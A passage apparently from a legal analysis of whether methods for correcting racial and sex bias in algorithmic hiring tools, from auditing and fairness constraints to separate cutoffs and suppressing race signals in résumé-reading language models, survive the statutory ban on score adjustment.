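Salem and colleagues suggest that an outside vendor could work out the ranges and give the employer only the resulting ranking. The employer would not see anyone's race, but the ranking would still depend on it. A safer approach is to base each person's margin on how much relevant evidence there is about them. A white applicant with an unusual career might get a wide margin, and a Black applicant with a conventional career might get a narrow one. The average margin might still differ by race, but changing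 an applicant's recorded race would not change the result.

### Comparing the methods

That last check, changing only an applicant's recorded race or sex, is useful for comparing methods of correcting an algorithm. The table lists them from least to most exposed to challenge under the ban, assuming the tool counts as a test.

| Method | Can changing only recorded race or sex change the applicant's result? | Exposure to the ban |
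|---|---|---|
| Auditing | No | Very low, since no score changes |
| Fairness constraint in training, with one scoring rule for all | No | Moderate, and higher if the developer adds it after seeing applicants' results |
| Error ranges that differ by group | Yes, when scores are close | High |
| Race or sex as an input | Yes | High |
| Separate cutoffs | Yes, for scores between the two cutoffs | Very high, since the ban names this practice |

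A fairness constraint is the hardest technique to classify because the finished model treats two identical files alike, but the developer chose it partly for its racial effects. Kennedy's remarks support choosing a model this way if doing so is part of designing a fair test, but count against it if it resembles changing New Haven's exam weights. The developer has a stronger case if it can also give a reason unrelated to race for preferring the model, such as better evidence that the model predicts performance.

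Bent suggests a variation for public employers, who must also satisfy the Constitution. The developer would hide each applicant's race from the model and require its predictions to stay similar if an applicant's neighborhood changed from a poor, mostly minority one to a wealthy, mostly white one. This has an advantage under the ban because a white applicant from the poor neighborhood benefits too. But a court that looked at the developer's purpose could still object.

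An employer can argue that the ban does not cover using race or sex as an input, because the words "adjust" and "alter" imply an earlier score to change, and a model that takes race into account from the start may never produce one. But a court would probably not let the employer escape the ban by combining the scoring and the adjustment in one step, because the employer would still be scoring identical answers differently by race.

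Language models that read résumés may pick up race or sex from a name or a college. A developer can try to find and suppress the signals inside the model that carry this information, so that two résumés that differ only in the name get the same score. This should be easier to defend than the other corrections that change scores, because it aims to stop the model from using race or sex. It would be harder to defend if the developer kept adjusting the model until each group passed at the same rate.
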